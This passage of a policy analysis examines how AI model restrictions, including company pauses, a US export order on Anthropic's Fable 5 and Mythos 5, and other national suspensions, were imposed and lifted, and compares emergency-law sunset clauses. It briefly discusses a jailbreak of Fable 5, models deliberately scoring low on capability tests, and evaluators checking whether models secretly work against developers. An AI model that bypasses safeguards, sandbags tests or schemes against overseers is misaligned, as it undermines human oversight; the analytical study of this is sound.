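The pretraining delay has involved the most visible activity. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These figures measure effort, and a company can reach them without becoming secure. Amodei did not say how few problems must remain before training can begin. WPXI reported that he did commit to extending the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

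The release pause restricts public access most directly. Amodei, as quoted by Johnson, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The condition is closely tied to the danger, because a better classifier makes misuse harder. It also makes sense for the standard to rise with capability, and a developer could quantify this. Suppose testers find that a harmful request that gets through is three times as likely to lead to an attack with the new model as with the old one. If the old classifier lets 0.9% of harmful requests through, the new one must let through no more than 0.3% to keep the expected damage the same. About 1,000 varied attempts without a success would be fair evidence that it meets this limit. Without such a figure, ending the pause next week or next year would be equally consistent with what Anthropic announced.

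Internal use needs separate treatment because a model can do harm before any customer has it, as the break-ins during testing showed. Amodei described the limits on one model's internal deployment as a delay Anthropic had accepted while it did more testing and strengthened its monitoring. The 14-day wait is a standing rule that Anthropic calls an experiment. It exempts research on alignment, security and safety.

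Of the four measures, only the 14-day wait ends after a fixed number of days, and it is also the only one whose end is unrelated to the danger. On day 15 Anthropic may use the model regardless of the test results, unless another rule prevents it. The wait is useful because it slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that if Anthropic kept up the wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. He estimated that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues meanwhile. Using the same forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants the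 law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### OpenAI's shelved model

Two months earlier, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, KTVU reports. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters.

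The decision is good evidence that an internal standard can stop a commercial launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the result, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. This establishes who decides and when, which many restrictions don't. Whether outsiders can predict a review's outcome depends on how precisely OpenAI defines the standard for passing.

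OpenAI never lifted the restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra in the ordinary sense. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which made the question of lifting the restriction unimportant, much as a newer model did for Opus 4. Developers that release several models a year will often replace a restricted model before they gather the evidence needed to lift the restriction, so a useful relaxation criterion has to apply to the successor as well.

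OpenAI had also paused some of its training runs in August. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said at the time that the work would stop until the new requirements were met, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Anthropic's 14-day rule, by contrast, sets a date without a condition. OpenAI now wants a documented safety argument before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, are still an aspiration.

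### Limits that rise with confidence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people. Under the proposal, the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards.

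The proposal limits development more than access, but it is unusual in including relaxation in the design from the start. OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words of a text, each given the words before it, the perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, the same as if it picked at random from ten words each time. A probability of 1/8 gives a perplexity of 8, so a lower figure means a better model.

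Perplexity is easy to measure and changes fairly smoothly, but it is an awkward basis for a legal limit. Different models split text into different units, so developers would need to use the same text and correct for the difference. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. A developer could also stay under the limit by making its model score worse on the test, which is far easier than making it score better. OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations alongside perplexity would catch some of these problems.

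OpenAI suggests that the condition for going beyond the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning how reliably people or other systems can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This condition is closely related to the danger, because a developer needs to see what a model is doing to correct it.

The proposal does not specify a number for the first limit, who would measure models or judge the safeguards, or a penalty for exceeding the limit. OpenAI complains that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, citing its September pause in training and evaluation. A limit that nobody verifies or enforces would leave the company in the same position. As a first step, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, despite the commercial sensitivity of the data.

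### Who can see the restriction

The most serious criticism of all these measures is that the company sets the condition, judges whether it has met it and ends the restriction, while nobody else can observe the process. Tech Trenches argues this about Anthropic's pretraining delay, noting that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, as a commercial risk to investors, and a month later presented it to the public as leadership on safety. The 14-day wait has a similar weakness, because Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities research and which as safety research.

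The prospectus also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes the company did move the date. Holding back Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra also had commercial costs, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it. But none of this helps an outsider judge whether a restriction ends at the right time. Amodei accepts the general point, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

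His answer is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture for this role. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, can also request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. According to Anthropic's record of changes to its policy, the trust has had this power since April 2026 and approves the choice of reviewers.

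OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

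Apollo's terms are the most fully public. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

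Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fall short of what Altman promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports her comments and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has not delivered full employee-like access either, partly because any developer has trade secrets to protect.

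Embedded evaluators would help address the criticism that nobody can see the restriction. They could confirm when training begins, or check which research jobs used a new model during its first 14 days, without revealing a trade secret. They would do less to address the criticism that the company judges itself, because the developer still decides when to lift the restriction. For the release pause, a developer could change this by giving an evaluator the target for its classifiers in advance and agreeing not to release the next model until the evaluator has published whether the classifiers met it.

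## Government suspensions of AI services and how they ended

When a government suspends an AI service, an official decides whether the company has done enough for the service to resume. The table compares five such suspensions and one release that a government slowed.

| Case | Legal basis | Stated reason | Published exit conditions | Length | What changed | Can it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
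| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | EU data protection law | Misuse of personal data, no age checks | Detailed list with dates | 28 days | Privacy notices, opt-outs, age gate | Yes, under the same law |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy law, applied through advice | Privacy defects | Compliance with privacy law | 72 days, new downloads only | Privacy policy, data transfers | Yes, under the same law |
| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Communications law | Sexual deepfakes | Effective safeguards | 12 days | Limits on image editing | Yes, regulator still monitoring |
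| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Rules for online platforms | Sexual deepfakes | General terms only | 22 days | Written undertakings | Yes, expressly reserved |
| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export control law | Jailbreak, national security | None | 18 days, 14 for some Mythos 5 users | New classifier, three commitments | Yes, expressly reserved |
| United States, GPT-5.6, 2026 | None, an informal request | Advanced capabilities | None | 12 days | Nothing announced | Yes, by another request |

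### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. European law allows such authorities to impose temporary bans. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it in bulk to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about real people. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy the next day.

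The Garante's officials met OpenAI's managers on 5 April and published a list of requirements a week later. By 30 April the company had to explain on its website how it used data, rely on a different legal basis for training, and add an age gate. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data and have errors about themselves corrected. The Garante gave OpenAI until 15 May to start a publicity campaign and until 30 September to have a proper age-verification system running.

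OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, two days before the first deadline. It told the authority that it couldn't technically correct false statements in the model's output, but the list allowed deletion where correction was not feasible. Without that alternative, an impossible condition might have kept ChatGPT blocked.

The Garante let the service return before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. It made the suspension depend on changes OpenAI could make within weeks, such as adding notices, forms and an age gate. It dealt with the rest separately, including the much harder question of whether training on billions of web pages was legal. Its investigation continued until December 2024, when it fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

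### South Korea and DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission used a milder measure against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. The company admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. On the commission's advice, it stopped new downloads of its app on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

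The commission announced that downloads could resume once DeepSeek complied with Korean law, a much less specific condition than the list Italy had given OpenAI. In April it reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to the stores on 28 April.

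The suspension of DeepSeek lasted 72 days, the longest in the table, but was also the least disruptive. DeepSeek and its existing users had less reason to hurry than OpenAI and its Italian customers had in 2023.

### Malaysia, Indonesia and Grok

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent two notices to X and to xAI, Grok's developer, and considered their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. The regulator said the block would last until effective safeguards were in place.

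X announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and said it would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing the steps it was taking, and warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

Malaysia and Indonesia both relied heavily on the company's own account of what it had done when they restored access to Grok. In late January, Reuters reporters in other countries were still getting sexualised images from it. Their results don't show what Grok would have produced in Malaysia or Indonesia, but they are a good reason for regulators to run their own tests before accepting a company's undertaking.

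### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Two days later, during a call with White House officials about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also called officials about the model.

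On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. But a source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

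Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order, which arrived that evening, required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so by about 10pm it had cut off access for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the second ground applies only to a defined set of countries, while the order applied to foreigners from any country.

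The essay also questions whether using a model remotely counts as an export, since the user receives an answer and never sees the weights. The government can reply that rivals could copy the model by training on its answers. In a similar case, however, the export rules don't count giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

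Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government made its own assessments of frontier models. The department has not published an assessment that would let outsiders check this.

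The jailbreak also doesn't explain the whole order. It concerned Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who had little need for a jailbreak. Concern about who those partners were fits the restriction on Mythos 5 better. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to worries about China.

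A company that doesn't know which of two concerns led to an order can't tell what would get the order lifted. For example, a new classifier would help with the jailbreak but wouldn't address concerns about who owns a partner company.

### What the bypass exposed

According to officials, the bypass gave users of Fable 5 the full hacking ability of Anthropic's more advanced model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence. It says the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known.

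Anthropic later tested whether weaker models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Those three and five other models also matched the one piece of exploit code that Fable 5 had produced.

Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but she is an experienced specialist and her description matches the company's tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

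Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not that the technique would have failed on difficult ones. Testers could settle this by trying the technique on Fable 5 with 50 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found one or two, Anthropic would be right that the bypass added almost nothing, but if it found 40, the government would be right that the safeguards had failed. Neither side has published such a test.

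Anthropic has the better case on the public evidence, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, including its report that government testers praised the original safeguards.

The two sides also used different standards. An administration official told Axios that officials didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration, which wanted time to strengthen the government's own defences. On that view, the danger was the model behind the safeguards, and a weak jailbreak was worrying because a stronger one might follow. Anthropic was arguing about the marginal risk from this jailbreak, so its comparison with weaker models could be correct and still not persuade the official.

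### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks broke up two days later without an agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic and many outside experts think no developer can build such safeguards, which would mean the controls could never have ended on that condition. By 18 June, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the two sides were discussing how to judge whether a future jailbreak was serious. Anthropic and its partners published their first proposal for a severity scale at the end of June.

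The government relaxed the controls in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter said Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

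Fable 5 remained restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense because the government could choose who used that model. Nobody could choose who used Fable 5, a public model, so officials had to be satisfied with its safeguards before it could return.

Anthropic then trained its stricter classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. He did not publish the evaluation. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had led officials to withdraw the controls.

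In his letter Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes:

- to find and address security risks in the models proactively
- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these models and future ones
- to inform the government of any malicious activity

The last commitment is the easiest to check, because the government may learn of an attack from its victim and find that Anthropic never reported it. The first commitment is so broad that almost any serious jailbreak could look like a breach. Anthropic's voluntary promises to government testers, which include computing power for their work, add some detail. But *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the specific terms behind the letter have not been disclosed.

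Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This snapback has a much wider trigger than the one in the Iran nuclear agreement, and circumstances in AI change every month. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers, many of whom had lost a product they depended on, also had no part in the process.

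The published changes were modest compared with the disruption. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concluded that the company had effectively returned the market to where it stood before the order. Supporters of the order can reply that it got a known weakness fixed within three weeks and made Anthropic cooperate more closely. But by Sacks's own account, officials had first asked only for a fix or a withdrawal. If Anthropic is right that it never refused a fix, a published demand with a deadline of a few days might have achieved a similar result without cutting off hundreds of millions of people.

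Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut international work on AI safety. But a quick reversal is better than leaving a mistaken restriction in place. Trust suffered mostly because the administration did not publicly explain either the restriction or its reversal.

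### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners rather than to the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. According to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026), officials were approving access customer by customer.

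OpenAI went along but objected to the practice as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. In the same announcement, it gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

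The limit ended, as it had begun, with a private decision. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview started, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI had promised to keep testing the model's safeguards during the preview. But the government announced no standard that the model had to meet and no finding that it had met one, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned something that reassured them or just had no objections left.

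The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports this, since he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's process. A company that refuses might face a formal order the same evening, and it can't be sure of winning in court before its customers leave.

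### The executive order of June 2026

The process Kessler meant comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the controls on Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

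Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

The 30-day limit is the only one in the arrangement, and it applies only to the government's own access. The order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with trusted partners before the public gets it. That stage took 12 days for GPT-5.6, but the order's text would also allow it to last six months.

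The order also called for a detailed framework within 60 days. The administration finished it at the start of August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of its contents from people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the government's review, developers would limit their own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. The framework exempts open models, which are the hardest to restrict after release.

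Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued on 1 September to obtain the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government agreed that month to a narrower request but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

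On 30 October it sent the group an index of 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every record in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which includes the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials were therefore still deciding who could use unreleased models well after the dispute with Anthropic had ended.

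There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. The partners' names come from confidential customer lists. But officials could publish the steps of a review, its deadlines and the kinds of evidence that count without revealing any test questions. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, points out that the European Union can also demand access to advanced models for evaluation, but under powers that anyone can read in its AI Act.

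The public may also learn less about the tests. Administration officials told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gizmodo.

### Published conditions and the length of a suspension

Italy publicly listed its requirements, and OpenAI met them in 16 days. In the American case, the two sides worked out the requirements in private while the models were offline. Those requirements seem to have changed from a fix for one jailbreak to safeguards nobody could bypass, and then to a new classifier with three commitments.

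These cases don't show that published conditions shorten suspensions. The suspension with the most detailed conditions lasted 28 days, longer than four of the other five. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the same chatbot for the same reason and dealt with the same company, yet their blocks differed in length by ten days. The suspensions in Italy and the United States also differed by ten days, so that difference could easily come from how busy an office was or how hard users complained.

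The two cases also involved different threats. OpenAI could meet Italy's first deadline largely by adding notices and forms, which anyone could check. Anthropic had to train a classifier and persuade officials that it worked against people trying to defeat it. Even if officials wrote that requirement carefully, it would probably take longer to meet than a demand for a privacy notice.

The comparison also leaves out suspensions that never ended. In January 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company told it that it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. Listing conditions for lifting a suspension does little when the company rejects the regulator's authority. OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back, and Anthropic had even more reason to settle because it was preparing to go public.

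Italy's Garante published its conditions for lifting the suspension only after meeting OpenAI, so they did not replace negotiation. If it had published the same conditions with the original order and OpenAI had still taken 16 days to meet them, the suspension would have been 12 days shorter. But the Garante might not have known before the meeting that OpenAI couldn't correct false statements in the model's output, and demanding correction could have prolonged the suspension.

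The cases give much better evidence about accountability. On 28 April 2023, any Italian could compare ChatGPT with the authority's list to see which changes OpenAI had made. On 30 June 2026, the only explanations Americans had for why Fable 5 had become safe enough to use were a company's blog post and a letter that mentioned an unpublished evaluation.

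## Sunset and review clauses in emergency law

The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no end date, so the licence requirement would still be in force if Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had turned to other business. Legislators have long tried to prevent emergency powers from continuing through inattention by setting a date on which a power ends or must be reviewed.

A sunset clause ends an emergency power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A review clause only requires someone to re-examine the power at set times, so the power continues if nobody acts. A renewal rule specifies who may extend an expiring power, by what vote and for how long. It can make a sunset clause nearly meaningless, for instance by letting the minister who holds the power extend it with a signature.

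Legislatures often fail to act because they are busy or divided, so the default matters a lot. If parliament misses the date, a sunset clause reopens access, while a review clause keeps the restriction. The sunset clause is safer when the probability that the threat is real is below the break-even probability. That was 5% in the earlier example, where the restriction did users 2 units of harm a week and a real threat would do 40. For a restriction that does 30 units of harm a week, it is 75%.

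This calculation leaves out how a deadline affects people before it arrives. Officials who will lose a power in June have a reason to explain in April why they need it, and their critics have something to bargain over. Under a review clause, officials keep the power whether or not they persuade anyone.

### The Siracusa Principles

The best-known tests for how far an emergency measure may go come from human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, lets states limit certain rights, and suspend more of them in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984), written by experts at a meeting in Siracusa, set out what those exceptions require. The principles do not bind states, but courts and UN bodies refer to them.

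Under the test of necessity quoted in the Carter Center's collection of election standards, a limit on a right must rest on a ground that the treaty recognises, respond to a pressing public or social need, pursue a legitimate aim, and be proportionate to that aim. Suspending a right in an emergency also requires that the severity, duration and geographic scope of each measure be strictly necessary to deal with the threat and proportionate to its nature and extent. Officials must assess each measure individually, and a measure is not strictly necessary if ordinary powers would have been adequate.

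The principles require a state to end the suspension in the shortest time needed to end the emergency. They also call for prompt and periodic review by the legislature.

Restricting an AI model rarely suspends a treaty right, but the tests still help identify what was wrong with the June order. The order covered every foreigner in the world because of a jailbreak that a fix or a temporary withdrawal might have dealt with, so it does badly on scope and on whether milder measures would have been enough. The test of duration rightly limits a measure to "the shortest time needed", but it is harder to use because the officials who hold the power usually judge when that time is up. A sunset clause sets an end date instead of leaving it to their judgement.

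### American national emergencies

In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee found four national emergencies in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). It had set out to study the only one it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950. Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act in 1976. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* describes three main safeguards in the act. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end an emergency at any time by a resolution that the president could not veto, and it would consider every six months whether to do so.

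The yearly expiry has done little because the president both holds the powers and can renew them by publishing a notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. President Carter declared an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but President Reagan renewed the emergency every year he was in office, and so has every president since (Little, 2025).

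The Supreme Court removed the second safeguard in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, it held that Congress can't overrule the executive by a resolution that never goes to the president for signature or veto. Congress amended the Act two years later to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against the president's will therefore takes two thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of two thirds. The Congressional Research Service reports that members had submitted 16 such resolutions by February 2025. Only one had become law, the resolution President Biden signed in 2023 to end the COVID-19 emergency.

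Congress has mostly ignored the Act's six-monthly review clause, under which each house "shall meet to consider a vote" on every emergency. The Senate's foreign relations committee held two such meetings in 1980, on the Iran emergency, under a chairman who had helped to design the law. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another until a member introduced a resolution in the Congress of 2005–2006. Both houses now treat the clause as a chance to vote rather than a duty.

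Little counted around 40 emergencies in force in January 2025, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* has since put the number at 48. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 28 that presidents declared before 2000. Presidents had revoked 21 of these, sometimes only to replace them with new ones, and were still renewing six in 2025 and 2026. The status of the remaining one, a second Iranian emergency from April 1980, is unclear because no president seems ever to have renewed or ended it. Another lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. Presidents do end emergencies when they choose to, but neither the yearly deadline nor Congress clearly ended any of the 28.

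The same list shows how a president can use one power to get around the sunset clause on another. Congress used to give its export control law an expiry date. When the law lapsed, in 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 and 2001, the president declared an emergency and used emergency powers to keep the export rules in force. Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, yet presidents have kept renewing the 2001 emergency. One of the legal grounds Lutnick cited against Anthropic comes from the permanent law, so no expiry date would have forced Congress to vote on it.

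Reformers want emergencies to end automatically unless Congress approves them. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a bill that would set the limit at 30 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026) revives the idea and includes a ban on certain new declarations when Congress has not approved the first. Without such a ban, a president could declare the same emergency again every month.

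### Surveillance powers that Congress let lapse

Deadlines have had more effect on some American surveillance powers, which Congress itself has to renew. The Senate passed the USA PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1, and it became law six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and access to business records, were given new expiry dates, as was a third power that Congress had added in 2004.

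Renewing those three was much harder. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using the business-records power to collect the phone records of most Americans. When the powers next came up for renewal, in June 2015, Congress let them lapse briefly and then restored them without the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the two houses couldn't agree on terms and President Trump threatened a veto. Agencies could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

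Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was due to expire on 20 April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). The section lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of nearly 350,000 foreigners abroad each year, and officials can search the results for Americans' messages without a warrant. Members of both parties have wanted a warrant requirement for almost two decades.

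The House rejected a five-year renewal with some changes to a key surveillance law, blocked an 18-month renewal with no changes, and settled for a ten-day extension (Kim, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*, 2026). At the end of April it passed a three-year renewal with new limits on searches, but Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept. Congress instead passed a 45-day extension hours before the deadline (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a third extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired that month.

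Collection continued despite the lapse because existing court orders let the agencies carry on until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected. He still wanted a renewal soon, in case communications companies began refusing to cooperate.

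The nine-month grace period probably explains why Congress was willing to let the law expire. If collection had stopped overnight, few members would have risked letting the law expire, and the government could have won renewal on almost any terms. The grace period allowed reformers to hold out, and Ron Wyden, a senator who has fought the law for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. But it also removed any urgency, and by late November supporters were looking for a way to avoid the argument. Senator Mark Warner wanted to attach the renewal to a larger bill. Reform groups objected that if this were the defence bill, members would have to accept or reject both together, with no separate vote on a warrant.

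### Britain and France

The United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act combined a sunset clause with regular review. Parliament passed it within a week in March 2020 and set most of its powers to expire after two years. The House of Commons also had to vote every six months on whether the temporary powers should continue, and if it voted no, ministers had to end them within 21 days.

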